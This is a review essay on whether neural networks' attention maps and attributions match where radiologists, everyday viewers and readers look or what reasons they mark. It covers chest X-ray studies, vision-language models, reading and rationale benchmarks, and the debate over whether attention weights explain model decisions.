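A gaze map and an attribution map should differ even if the radiologist and the network decide in the same way, because the gaze map covers the whole search and the attribution map usually covers one label.

Radiologists often work through a checklist. *Seeing through experts' eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers the airways, breathing, circulation, diaphragm, and external and foreign material. Within the lungs, a radiologist may inspect the upper, middle and lower zones in turn, looking for the faint white lines of normal lung markings, whose absence can mean a collapsed lung. Radiologists also compare the left lung with the right. Because of these checks, some fixations that are useful for diagnosis fall on healthy tissue.

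Grad-CAM leaves out much of this because it sets negative values to zero, which removes from the pneumonia map any region that lowered the pneumonia score. If a clear lung led the radiologist to rule out pneumonia on that side and also lowered the network's pneumonia score, the gaze map would show that lung but the Grad-CAM map would not.

The effect on a score can be large. Suppose an X-ray has eight zones of equal size, with pneumonia in one and an enlarged heart in another. A radiologist looks at each of these two zones for six seconds and at each of the others for two. A perfect attribution map for pneumonia marks only the zone with pneumonia. Its correlation with the radiologist's gaze is 0.65, even though both are correct. A map that marked both findings equally would have a correlation of 1. This may be why Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues got their best scores by merging the maps for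 all 14 labels with equal weights, including labels for abnormalities the patient did not have.

One could instead try to extract the part of the gaze that belongs to one finding. Pham (2025) points out in *GazeSearch* that the existing recordings come from free viewing, so they don't show which fixations served the search for pneumonia. Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to work this out in *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, using the times at which radiologists mentioned each finding in their dictation. They had to assume something about how radiologists search, and they made three versions of the data:

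| Assumption | Fixations that count towards a finding |
|---|---|
| Radiologists look for one finding at a time | Those in a limited period linked to that finding |
| Radiologists notice whatever turns up | All those before the end of a sentence that mentions it |
| Radiologists scan first, then focus | The first few seconds, plus the limited period |

The same recording therefore yields three different gaze maps for pneumonia. Pham and colleagues say they cannot rule out any of the three assumptions, and that a single fixation can serve several findings at once. A network's agreement with "the radiologist's evidence for pneumonia" would depend on which assumption the researchers chose.

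### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues had radiologists outline each abnormality in a benchmark of attribution methods for chest X-rays. This avoids the problem of search, because the radiologist's outline and the model's map then both concern a single finding. *Shedding light on ai in radiology* (Neves, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benchmark's attribution maps usually located abnormalities worse than human experts did, especially when a lesion was small or had a complex shape.

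The benchmark covered seven attribution methods and ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings to set the human level. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its intersection over union with the reference outlines was 24% below the human level on average and 76% below for lung lesions. Grad-CAM was 29% below the human level on average when the test was only whether the map's brightest point fell inside the outline.

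The three radiologists' drawings also matched the reference outlines imperfectly, with their highest average overlap for any finding being 0.72, for enlarged hearts. For two findings, Grad-CAM overlapped more with the reference outlines than the radiologists' drawings did. The comparison slightly favored the radiologists, since they knew which findings were present before they began to draw.

The most instructive result was for medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes. The network was excellent at telling whether an X-ray showed one, with an AUC of 0.969, but its maps overlapped with the outlines by only 0.16. The network may have detected devices from something else in the image, or it may have detected them properly while Grad-CAM's maps were too coarse to trace a thin tube. A poor match can come from a bad model, a bad map or both, and the benchmark's design gave no way to tell which.

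Outlines also leave out the healthy tissue that helped the radiologist reach the diagnosis. *Is our attention misplaced?* compares radiologists' annotations with the attention of vision transformers and with the pixels that most affect the output of convolutional networks. Such studies can test whether a network depends on the diseased area, but they provide little evidence about whether it reached its diagnosis as a radiologist would.

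### Shortcuts outside and inside the lungs

Mismatches between models and radiologists have been more informative than agreement. The best-known case did not involve eye tracking. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) noticed that the X-rays of patients with and without the disease often came from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections would also predict the label.

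In DeGrave and colleagues' study of networks that diagnosed an infection from chest X-rays, attribution maps often marked places outside the lungs, such as the edges of the image and the letters that technicians add to show left and right. Radiologists would not use those letters to diagnose an infection. The maps led the researchers to suspect that the networks relied on such cues, and the networks' worse performance on X-rays from other hospitals supported this suspicion. The researchers also warned that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut, because the same cue may work there too.

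This is strong evidence because the mismatch was extreme. Radiologists differ in how long they look at the lower left lung, but they all ignore the lettering when deciding whether someone is infected, so the problem was clear without a gaze map or human ceiling.

A network that relied on a shortcut inside the lungs would pass the same check. Patients with a collapsed lung often get a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung. On an X-ray, the drain lies over the lung and often points towards the top of it, where the trapped air tends to collect. A network that had learned to recognise drains would correctly label many X-rays of patients under treatment. Its map would be bright over the upper lung, as a radiologist's gaze map might be. But the network would miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

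Some shortcuts have no specific location. Two hospitals' machines may produce images with slightly different contrast or grain. These differences appear in the lungs as well as the background, so a network could pick them up from the lungs alone. Detecting such a shortcut requires changing the cue or testing on images without it, for example by scoring the network only on patients with a collapsed lung and no drain.

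### Medical vision-language models

Recent work has moved to vision-language models, which can write a report or answer questions about an X-ray. Several models whose developers report human-like attention were also trained on radiologists' gaze, so the agreement comes partly from that training.

*Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) describes one such model, CoGaze. The researchers found that the heat maps it predicted consistently covered the regions where radiologists had looked. They also fine-tuned the model to detect collapsed lungs and tuberculosis, and made Grad-CAM maps for each. The maps mainly marked the edges and tops of the lungs for collapsed lungs and the upper parts for tuberculosis, which is where each condition typically appears. The paper describes these patterns as aligned with "expert diagnostic reasoning".

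The maps make it less likely that the model relies on a crude shortcut such as lettering. But we would expect similar maps from a model that had merely learned where each disease usually occurs or, for collapsed lungs, from one that had learned to spot drains. To show anything about reasoning, the researchers would have to find cases where these explanations predict different answers, such as a patient with tuberculosis in an unusual place.

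Lee and colleagues make a similar claim for GazeX, which learned from more than 30,000 key frames of five radiologists' gaze. They treat the gaze patterns that radiologists share as a sign of the expert knowledge behind a diagnosis. The paper's preprint, *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), measures those patterns on 41 X-rays that all five radiologists had read. When the researchers divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid, the four central squares, which contain the lungs and heart, consistently received the most viewing time. The radiologists' gaze paths had an average correlation of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically.

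The central squares are again what one would expect from the lung outline. The gaze paths are more informative because they record order as well as place, but radiologists who follow the same checklist would produce correlated paths whatever was wrong with the patient. Comparing two radiologists' paths on X-rays of different patients would show how much of the 0.55 comes from habit.

GazeX also shows that where radiologists look can differ from where the evidence is. Lee and colleagues tested whether the model could locate the finding described by a sentence in a report. It did much better than general medical models, but tended to mark a wider region than the correct box. They attribute this to its training on blurred maps of where radiologists had looked. Learning from gaze made the model search more like a radiologist but locate the finding less precisely.

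In *From Human Attention to Diagnosis*, Lvov and Pershin (2025) applied the logit lens to LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model. This technique translates a model's intermediate states into the words they make most likely. A second model used the results to predict the sequence and duration of radiologists' fixations. Its predictions were 20–30% more similar to real gaze paths than those of competing methods.

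This is good evidence that LLaVA-Med's internal states contain information related to where radiologists look. It is much weaker evidence that LLaVA-Med uses this information as radiologists do, because the second model had to learn to turn those states into eye movements. A model can represent the heart's outline in detail and still answer a question about heart size by guessing the most common answer.

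In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues observe that researchers widely use attribution maps to explain these models' answers, but have largely not verified that the maps reflect the evidence the models used. They therefore developed a causal framework for evaluating the maps on questions about chest X-rays. In a causal test, a researcher might hide the area that an expert had marked and ask the question again. If the answer changes only when that area is hidden, the model depends on it, and an attribution map that highlights other areas is wrong, even if it closely follows a radiologist's gaze.

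## Comparisons with people viewing everyday images

Viewing everyday photographs takes no expertise, so researchers can use them to compare models with hundreds or thousands of people instead of five radiologists. They can also vary the task. People look at different parts of a photograph when they describe it, answer a question about it or search it for a bottle. If a model relies on the same parts of an image as people do, its attribution map should also change with the task.

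### Answering questions about pictures

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, compared people with models that answer questions about photographs. About 800 online workers produced nearly 60,000 maps by rubbing blurred pictures with the cursor to sharpen them. The maps depended on the question. In the same photograph, workers sharpened the floor when asked about the type of surface, and the player and racket when asked about the game.

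These workers were shown the answer because, in pilot studies, people who didn't know it often stopped too soon, for example after finding two players in a picture that contained three. The researchers asked them to sharpen as few regions as possible while leaving enough for someone else to answer the question. A second group of people scored 78.7% on these partly sharpened pictures and 80.0% on the originals, so the maps mark nearly all the evidence a person needs. But the maps are closer to human rationales than to gaze maps, because the workers were pointing out evidence for an answer they already knew.

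| Map | Rank correlation with human maps | After dropping human maps that favour the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's | 0.623 | – |
| Saliency model that ignores the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Central blob | 0.458 | – |
| Best question-answering map | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |

The question-answering models' attention maps matched human attention less closely than two maps made without using the questions. One was a blob in the middle of every picture, and the other came from a saliency model that predicts where people look when they have no particular task. Das and colleagues concluded that the models did not seem to attend to the same regions as people.

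To remove centre bias, the researchers dropped every human map that correlated positively with the central blob. This almost guaranteed that the saliency model would score badly, because its own maps correlated at 0.877 with the blob. The small positive scores of the question-answering models are more informative, because a preference for the centre could not produce them. However, the researchers did not measure how well people agreed with each other on this smaller set, so it is hard to say how far 0.114 falls short of human agreement.

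These models answered only about 60% of questions correctly and are now of historical interest, but the study's main lesson still applies. A correlation with human attention can look like a modest success if it isn't compared with a simple baseline. The models' correlation was 0.26, and a blob's was 0.46.

### Regions that help both people and networks

*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reported much better agreement. The researchers measured human attention to 25 images in six ways. Three came from existing eye-tracking data. For the others, people rated how recognisable small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, or reproduced a dot's position from memory. The researchers then combined each image's six attention maps into one that captured what they shared.

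The best network map had an average correlation of 0.71 with this combined human map. It came from applying a version of guided backpropagation to AlexNet, a simple image classifier from 2012. Guided backpropagation traces a classifier's output back to individual pixels and keeps only the positive signals. Maps from many newer networks matched people less well.

The attribution method explained 35.9% of the variation in agreement, compared with 25.3% for the network's architecture and 1.5% for its training images. AlexNet's higher agreement may therefore not mean that it sees more like a person than its successors do. Maps based on guided backpropagation had an average correlation of 0.51 with the combined human map, while Grad-CAM and similar methods averaged 0.27. Even for AlexNet, Grad-CAM gave a much poorer match. The network makes its decisions in the same way whichever method a researcher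 uses to draw the map, so at least one of the two scores must be a poor measure of how human-like those decisions are.

Langlois and colleagues also used the maps as masks. They multiplied each picture by a network's map, so that only the regions it marked stayed clearly visible, and showed the result to people for 200 milliseconds. People recognised the content better when the mask came from the same picture than when it came from a different one. This benefit was larger for the guided backpropagation maps than for the Grad-CAM maps. When the researchers instead masked pictures with human maps, networks ranked their original label higher if the map came from the same picture.

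These experiments show that the regions a network's map marks are useful to people and that the regions people mark are useful to networks. Measuring overlap can't show this. However, the comparison is lenient because a mask from another picture may hide the object. People and networks may also use different features of the same region, such as outline and texture.

Gaze maps also helped the networks less than maps of the patches people found recognisable. People's judgements of which parts of an image are informative may therefore be a better guide to what a classifier needs than where people look.

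### Simple maps that beat trained models

Studies of captioning models use the attention weights directly, without an attribution method. Christian and colleagues trained four such models on the same data and compared them with 49 people on 200 photographs. Each model had an encoder, which processes the image, and a decoder, which writes the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. The decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that reads and writes one word at a time while updating a running memory.

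The researchers also scored two general vision-language models, Molmo and Qwen3.5, and several simple maps. One map marked edges, and another outlined every person in the photograph. GBVS, a classic saliency model, marked places that stood out from the rest of the image. The table gives each score as a percentage of the agreement between two people, before and after statistically removing centre bias. People described the scene in one task and said what someone in the picture was paying attention to in the other.

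| Map | Describing: raw | Describing: corrected | Someone's attention: raw | Someone's attention: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| Vision transformer encoder, LSTM | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
| Vision transformer encoder, transformer | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
| Molmo | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5 | 66 | 32 | 76 | 54 |
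| Average gaze on other photographs | 94 | −3 | 74 | −2 |
| GBVS | 92 | 21 | 76 | 20 |
| Edges | 80 | 66 | 67 | 53 |
| Outline of people | 80 | 72 | 98 | 92 |

All the models still matched human gaze after the correction. GBVS lost most of its score because its maps were nearly the same as average gaze. Molmo did best of the models, and its corrected score of 89% when describing scenes is far more impressive than any result from 2016.

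But the simple maps did surprisingly well. When people were describing a scene, the edge map, after correction, matched their attention better than any of the four trained models did. When the task was to say what someone in the picture was paying attention to, the outline of people beat every model, including Molmo, even though it marks every person equally and contains no information about what they are looking at.

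The comparison somewhat favours the simple maps, because the researchers blurred most of them by whatever amount gave the best score and left the models' maps unblurred. The comparison is still a good reason to be cautious about Molmo's high scores. Molmo's maps resembled the edge map more than any other model's did, so some of its agreement with people may come from attending to places with a lot of visual detail.

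Among the four trained models, the ones that best matched gaze were also the least selective. People concentrated their gaze on the equivalent of about 18 to 26 of the 196 patches in an image, while the LSTM decoders spread their weights almost evenly over about 195. The decoders could still score well because rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches' weights, not on how much the weights differ. If a model gives nearly every patch the same weight, its attention barely affects which information reaches the caption. A high score then shows that tiny differences in weight follow human gaze, but not that the model selects information as people do.

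The LSTM decoders' maps also changed less between the two tasks than human gaze did. The transformer decoders' maps were more selective and changed more between tasks, but they were worse at matching where people looked. Which decoder is more humanlike therefore depends on the property of attention being measured.

Brain data complicate the ranking further. Christian and colleagues used the models' attention maps to predict brain activity in eight people who had viewed other photographs in a scanner. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on the encoder, whereas agreement with gaze had depended mainly on the decoder. The maps were worst at predicting activity in the parietal cortex, a region that researchers often associate with controlling attention. The people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre of each image and did a memory task, and this difference in tasks may partly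 explain why the two comparisons gave different results.

### Searching for something that isn't there

If a model's priorities change with its goal in the same way as people's, neither centre bias nor a fixed preference for edges can explain the whole match. Han Zhang tested this in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* with 4,887 photographs. Ten people had searched each photograph for a particular object, such as a bottle or a stop sign, and another ten had looked at it freely to prepare for a memory test.

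Zhang gave matching instructions to two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. For each picture, the models gave coordinates for the locations they would examine, and Zhang turned these into a map. Zhang made a second kind of map from the models' attention weights. For search, this map showed which parts of the image received more attention from the object's name than from the rest of the prompt.

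| Search map | Object in the picture? | Correlation with search gaze | Correlation with free-viewing gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, named locations | Yes | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, named locations | No | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Gemma, named locations | Yes | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Gemma, named locations | No | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen, attention weights | Yes | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Qwen, attention weights | No | 0.21 | 0.15 |
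| Gemma, attention weights | Yes | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, attention weights | No | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Every search map matched searchers' gaze more closely than free viewers' gaze. The maps of named locations for free viewing matched free viewers' gaze more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 to 0.35 for searchers' gaze.

The results for pictures that contained the object are less remarkable than they look. People searching for a stop sign look at it once they find it, typically after two or three fixations. The prompt also told the models to point to the object if it was clearly visible. Any system that can locate a stop sign would therefore score highly on this test, however it does so. A map of the stop sign would also match free viewing poorly, because people memorising a scene look at many other things.

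When the object is absent, people look where it would probably be, so a model can match them only if it has learned something about where such objects are usually found. In one scene of a buffet table with cakes and stacked plates but no bottle, Qwen suggested looking behind the plates and near what it identified as an umbrella stand. Zhang used only scenes where the object would have fitted in, such as a kitchen without a visible sink, so neither people nor models could rule it out from the type of scene alone.

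For these pictures, Qwen's correlation with search gaze was 0.45, compared with 0.30 for a model trained on people's gaze during free viewing and 0.54 for a model trained on gaze from the same collection. Centre bias is unlikely to explain Qwen's correlation, because the locations that the models named during search did not cluster near the middle, although people's fixations did. This is fairly good evidence that the models have knowledge about scenes similar to what guides human search.

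The evidence from inside the models is weaker. Gemma's attention weights correlated at 0.63 with search gaze when the object was present but only 0.15 when it was absent, so the higher figure mostly reflects finding the object. Zhang also used 54 other pictures to choose the layers whose weights best matched human gaze, separately for each task. This may have contributed to the difference between the tasks, because one set of maps came from layers chosen to fit search gaze and the other from layers chosen to fit free-viewing gaze.

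Qwen may have similar knowledge to people about where objects are likely to be, but use it differently. People look at likely places to decide whether the object is there. Qwen wrote out its reasoning before it answered, and in these pictures it often concluded that the object was absent and then listed places where one might expect it. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but if it does, the places it listed did not help it decide.

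The order of the locations supports the same conclusion. Zhang compared it with the order of human fixations, using a random reordering of the same locations as a baseline. During search, the models did almost no better than the baseline. A baseline of this kind is necessary because always fixating the centre gets surprisingly high scores on common measures of how human-like a path of fixations is, as *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* reports.

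Zhang concludes that similar behaviour does not imply an equivalent mechanism, and notes that these models have no eyes to move. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) studies search without comparing locations, by testing whether the same searches are difficult for people and models.

### Asking a model where people look

One of Zhang's two kinds of map uses attention weights, which are part of the computation that produces an answer, and the other uses locations that the model names as its answer. A list of the places that someone would examine shows what the model has learned about scenes and people, but not which parts of the image it would use for a different task.

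A vision-language model can predict human gaze well without processing images as people do. These models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and pictures, which probably include a good deal about what people notice. Similarly, a web designer could learn from a textbook that visitors look first at faces and large headings, but that knowledge would tell us little about how the designer's own eyes move.

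Several studies have asked models directly about visual attention. Lin, Ye and Lau (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models See Like Humans?*, built a benchmark of more than 85,000 items that includes questions about where people look and in what order. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded where ten students looked in 33 scenes, some of which contained hazards such as traffic. They then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for 20 to 25 points per scene and blurred the points into a map.

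The maps had an average correlation of 0.515 with the students' gaze and an AUC of 0.806. Wang and Vallejo call the maps "risk heatmaps" and suggest that GPT-4o captures something of the human tendency to notice threats. But they had prompted the model to predict the average fixations of many viewers and to favour the centre slightly. They also told it to give high weights to faces, people, vehicles and hazards, so it did not have to discover that hazards attract attention.

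Nobody in the study judged how dangerous a scene was, either. The students expected to choose the pictures they liked most and least, and GPT-4o predicted gaze. Wang and Vallejo also give no score for a central blob. On the photographs that Bylinskii and colleagues used, a blob reached an AUC of 0.78, although the two studies defined fixated locations differently. To learn whether people and GPT-4o recognise danger in the same way, researchers would have to ask both to judge the danger, then change the scene to see what their judgements depended on.

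A larger study suggests that predicting gaze and doing a task are separate abilities. *UIGaze* (Song, Lee and Seo, 2026) asked nine models to predict where people would look on 1,980 webpages, posters, and desktop and phone screens. The human data came from 62 people who viewed the images for seven seconds each.

| Model | Correlation after 1 second of viewing | After 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.217 | 0.408 |
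| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.227 | 0.344 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.059 | 0.144 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 0.078 | 0.086 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the models capture how people explore a screen better than where they look first. This is plausible, since a model that picks out the important parts of a webpage will select places that people eventually look at. But a seven-second gaze map also combines more fixations than a one-second map, so it is probably less noisy and more spread out. That would make it easier to match with 30 to 50 blurred points, even if the model did not capture how people explore.

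Some of the differences between models may also have little to do with attention. A Gemini Pro model had the highest correlation of the four models in Wang and Vallejo's study, at 0.571, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked near the bottom here. The pictures and prompts differed, and the versions may have too. Even so, such a large difference suggests that the scores partly reflect how well a model responds to a particular way of asking for coordinates.

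After seven seconds of viewing, UI-TARS has the lowest score of the nine models, even though its developers built it to operate interfaces by clicking and typing. It may have struggled to list dozens of points, since its usual task is to choose the next action. Its low score doesn't mean that it misunderstands the screen, because a model can find the button that submits a form without knowing that most people will look at the photograph first.

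## Comparisons with readers and with marked reasons

Text is already divided into words, so researchers can compare people and models without blurring fixations into heat maps. They record how long people look at each word, or ask people to highlight the words that justify an answer, and then compare the result with the weight a model gives the same words. They can also delete words and run the model again, which tests more directly whether its answer depends on them.

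### Gaze in reading

In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) examined whether models answer questions about a text more accurately when their attention is more like a reader's. Twenty-three people read film plot summaries of 200 to 250 words and answered questions about them. The researchers gave the same questions to LSTMs, convolutional networks and XLNet, a transformer from 2019, using nine trained versions of each. For each of 32 summaries, they counted how many versions answered correctly and calculated the KL divergence between people's gaze and the versions' average attention weights.

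| Network | Accuracy | Correlation between divergence from gaze and number of correct versions |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 |
| Convolutional | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

Lower divergence means a closer match, so the two older designs did better on the summaries where their attention was more human-like. XLNet was the most accurate model but showed no such relationship, and its attention was significantly less like human gaze than the LSTMs'. Sood and colleagues conclude that similarity to human attention does not guarantee the best performance.

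The accuracy figures support that conclusion better than the correlations do. XLNet's versions answered nearly all of the 32 questions correctly, so its attention had few failures to predict. The strong correlations for the other two networks may partly result from the study's design. The researchers picked 16 summaries on which most of these networks failed and 16 on which most succeeded, and different people read the two sets. Any other difference between the two sets of summaries or readers could have contributed to the correlations.

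How well a transformer matches readers also depends on how researchers extract its attention. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used eye-tracking recordings of 12 people reading film reviews to judge whether the reviews were positive, and Wikipedia sentences to find a stated relation. Averaging the attention weights in a transformer's last layer gave little or no correlation with gaze. Attention flow, which treats the weights in successive layers as pipes of different widths and computes how much could flow from each word through the whole network, gave a much stronger correlation. Sood and colleagues used only XLNet's last layer, so another method might have shown a closer match to readers.

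Brandl and colleagues compared the transformers with two simpler predictors. The first was how rare each word is in a large collection of British English. The second was the E-Z Reader, a psychological model that predicts fixation times from properties such as a word's frequency and predictability, but not from the reader's task. For 48 of the Wikipedia sentences, the researchers had recordings of both ordinary reading and reading for the task.

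| Predictor | Correlation with ordinary reading | Correlation with reading for the task |
|---|---|---|
| People's gaze in the other condition | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BERT trained on the task, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| BERT, average of last layer | 0.12 | 0.12 |

BERT, a transformer from 2018, matches people's gaze nearly as well as their own two readings match each other. But word rarity achieves most of that match without any information about what the sentence means. On the film reviews, word rarity and the E-Z Reader matched gaze better than any transformer did. How long people look at a word also depends on its length, an effect that Brandl and colleagues say transformers fail to capture.

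Training BERT on the task did not improve its match with readers, and it matched task reading no better than ordinary reading. The opposite would be expected in both cases if BERT matched readers because it was solving the task as they did. Its attention flow was also a weak guide to which of the important words people dwelt on. On the film reviews, the correlation was only 0.16 among nouns and 0.12 among names. Much of the overall agreement probably comes from separating words such as "of" and "the" from everything else.

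Human gaze did not consistently show which words a task required. Brandl and colleagues gave trained BERT models only a few words of each sentence, then gradually added more in the order of importance given by each map. Two small networks trained from scratch picked out the useful words best, although their maps matched gaze less well than attention flow did. The order based on human gaze came next for finding relations, but it was no better than the E-Z Reader's for judging reviews. The researchers suggest that people reading for a task still largely follow their ordinary reading habits. *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) found that those habits do change with the task.

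### Scoring marked reasons

Highlighting should depend less on reading habits than gaze does, because people mark only what they think supports their answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gathered seven collections of texts with human rationales into one benchmark. They score an explanation's agreement with the human rationale separately from its faithfulness, which they measure by deleting words. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its answer $j$ when it reads the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation marks. Then

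$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without the marked words. For example, if a model gives "forest" a probability of 0.9 from the whole question, 0.3 without the marked words and 0.8 from the marked words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score, because the model should give nearly the same probability from the marked words alone.

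DeYoung and colleagues used these scores to compare attention weights, gradients and LIME. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. In the table, agreement is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a method ranks human-marked words above the others.

| Task | Agreement: attention | Agreement: LIME | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: LIME |
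|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Questions that need several sentences | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Of the three methods, attention weights agreed best with people on five of the seven tasks but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. Choosing the method that agreed best with people would therefore usually have meant choosing the one whose marked words mattered least to the model's predictions.

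These deletion tests may favour LIME, which also works by altering the text. Like occlusion, they leave gaps in sentences, and the gaps themselves may confuse a model.

### Whether human reasons are enough for a model

The same tests can show whether a model relies on the words that people marked. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran these tests on six datasets with four kinds of model, from simple logistic regression to RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT. They reversed the sufficiency score so that 1 is best.

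Human rationales, the words people marked as reasons, were often not enough for a model to make its prediction without the rest of the text. On five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. Deleting them also hurt RoBERTa more than it hurt the simple models. RoBERTa seems to have relied more on the marked words while also using more of the surrounding text.

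Some of the failures occurred because annotators' highlighting was incomplete. One text said that the album *No Way Out* came out on July 1, 1997, and the question was whether it was released in 1997. The annotator surely used the album's title but overlooked it when highlighting, and the sufficiency score was 0.005. In another case, someone marked one insult in an abusive comment but missed a second, so deleting the first barely changed the model's answer.

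Other failures were the model's. Someone marked "sits" and "laying" as the reason two descriptions of a man on a couch contradict each other. Those two words are all a person needs, but the model's sufficiency score was only 0.002. Comprehensiveness was 0.999, so the model depended on the two words but could not reach the answer from them alone, which means it had not learned the person's rule.

A high sufficiency score can also be uninformative. RoBERTa tended to classify comments as harmless by default, so a rationale with no words could score 0.971. Carton and colleagues therefore adjust the scores to account for the model's output when it gets no text, much as researchers correct gaze scores for centre bias.

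They also tested RoBERTa on the human rationales alone. Accuracy rose on questions that required several sentences, even though the model's probability for its original answer often fell. The marked sentences contained good evidence, and the rest of the passage had been misleading the model. Human rationales can thus show what a model should use even when they poorly reflect what it does use.

### Whose reasons

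People who agree on an answer can still mark different reasons for it. For example, two people might both choose "bus depot" when asked where they would find people standing in a line outside, but one might mark "people standing" as the reason and the other "a line outside".

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, tested whether such differences follow age and ethnicity. They recruited equal numbers of younger and older Black, Latino and white annotators, 744 people in six groups. Everyone chose their own answers before highlighting words. The researchers then compared the highlighting with attribution maps from 16 transformers, using only the texts on which all six groups gave the same answer.

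On two collections of reviews, the models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, and they tended to match white annotators best. The age pattern did not hold for white annotators on film reviews. On common-sense questions, there was little difference between the groups. A model's agreement with a group's answers did not predict its agreement with that group's reasons.

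The differences were modest. Agreement averaged an F1 of 0.29 across models, with an average gap of 0.054 between the groups a model matched best and worst. Only one person from each group highlighted each text, so individual habits add noise. White annotators' highlighting was also more like everyone else's on average, which may partly explain why the models matched it better. Still, a model's agreement with "human" reasons may depend on which people supplied them.

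Larger models were generally more accurate, but in most of the tests they agreed less with people's reasons. This fits the result for XLNet and is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become more accurate by reasoning more like people.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many of these comparisons rely on attention weights, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the weights explain anything. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance. Jain and Wallace also kept the rest of a trained network fixed while they either shuffled its attention weights or searched for weights as unlike the originals as possible, and found that very different weights could produce the same output. In a review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", the search moved all the weight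 to one arbitrary word, and the network still classified the review as positive with near certainty.

This can happen because, as DeYoung and colleagues point out, a network mixes information between words before it applies attention. By then, the numbers that represent an actor's name may already include information from the word "brilliant" next to it. A weight on the name is then partly a weight on "brilliant", although a heat map would highlight only the name.

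Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about gradients but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had invented new weights separately for each text, and no trained network had actually produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. They then proposed tests that treat the network as a whole:

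- They gave every word the same weight. On two news-sorting tasks, this barely changed the results (for example, from an F1 of 0.964 to 0.960), so attention could not explain much there in the first place.
- They trained the same network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies without anyone trying to change it. On one medical task, it varied a great deal.
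- They trained complete networks to give the same answers as the original with attention as different as possible. This worked, though the weights could not move as far as Jain and Wallace's had. On film reviews, one such network was as accurate as the original with clearly different attention.
- They passed the weights to a simpler network that reads each word in isolation. With the original weights, it reached an F1 of 0.905 on film reviews, compared with 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to differ.

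The last test is the best evidence that attention weights carry information about which words matter. But on one of the four tasks, diagnosing anaemia, the alternative weights worked just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should make people cautious about looking for a single faithful account in the weights.

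The third test matters most for comparisons with people. If two networks give the same answers with different attention patterns, one may match human gaze much better than the other. The better match would reflect chance differences in training more than the requirements of the task.

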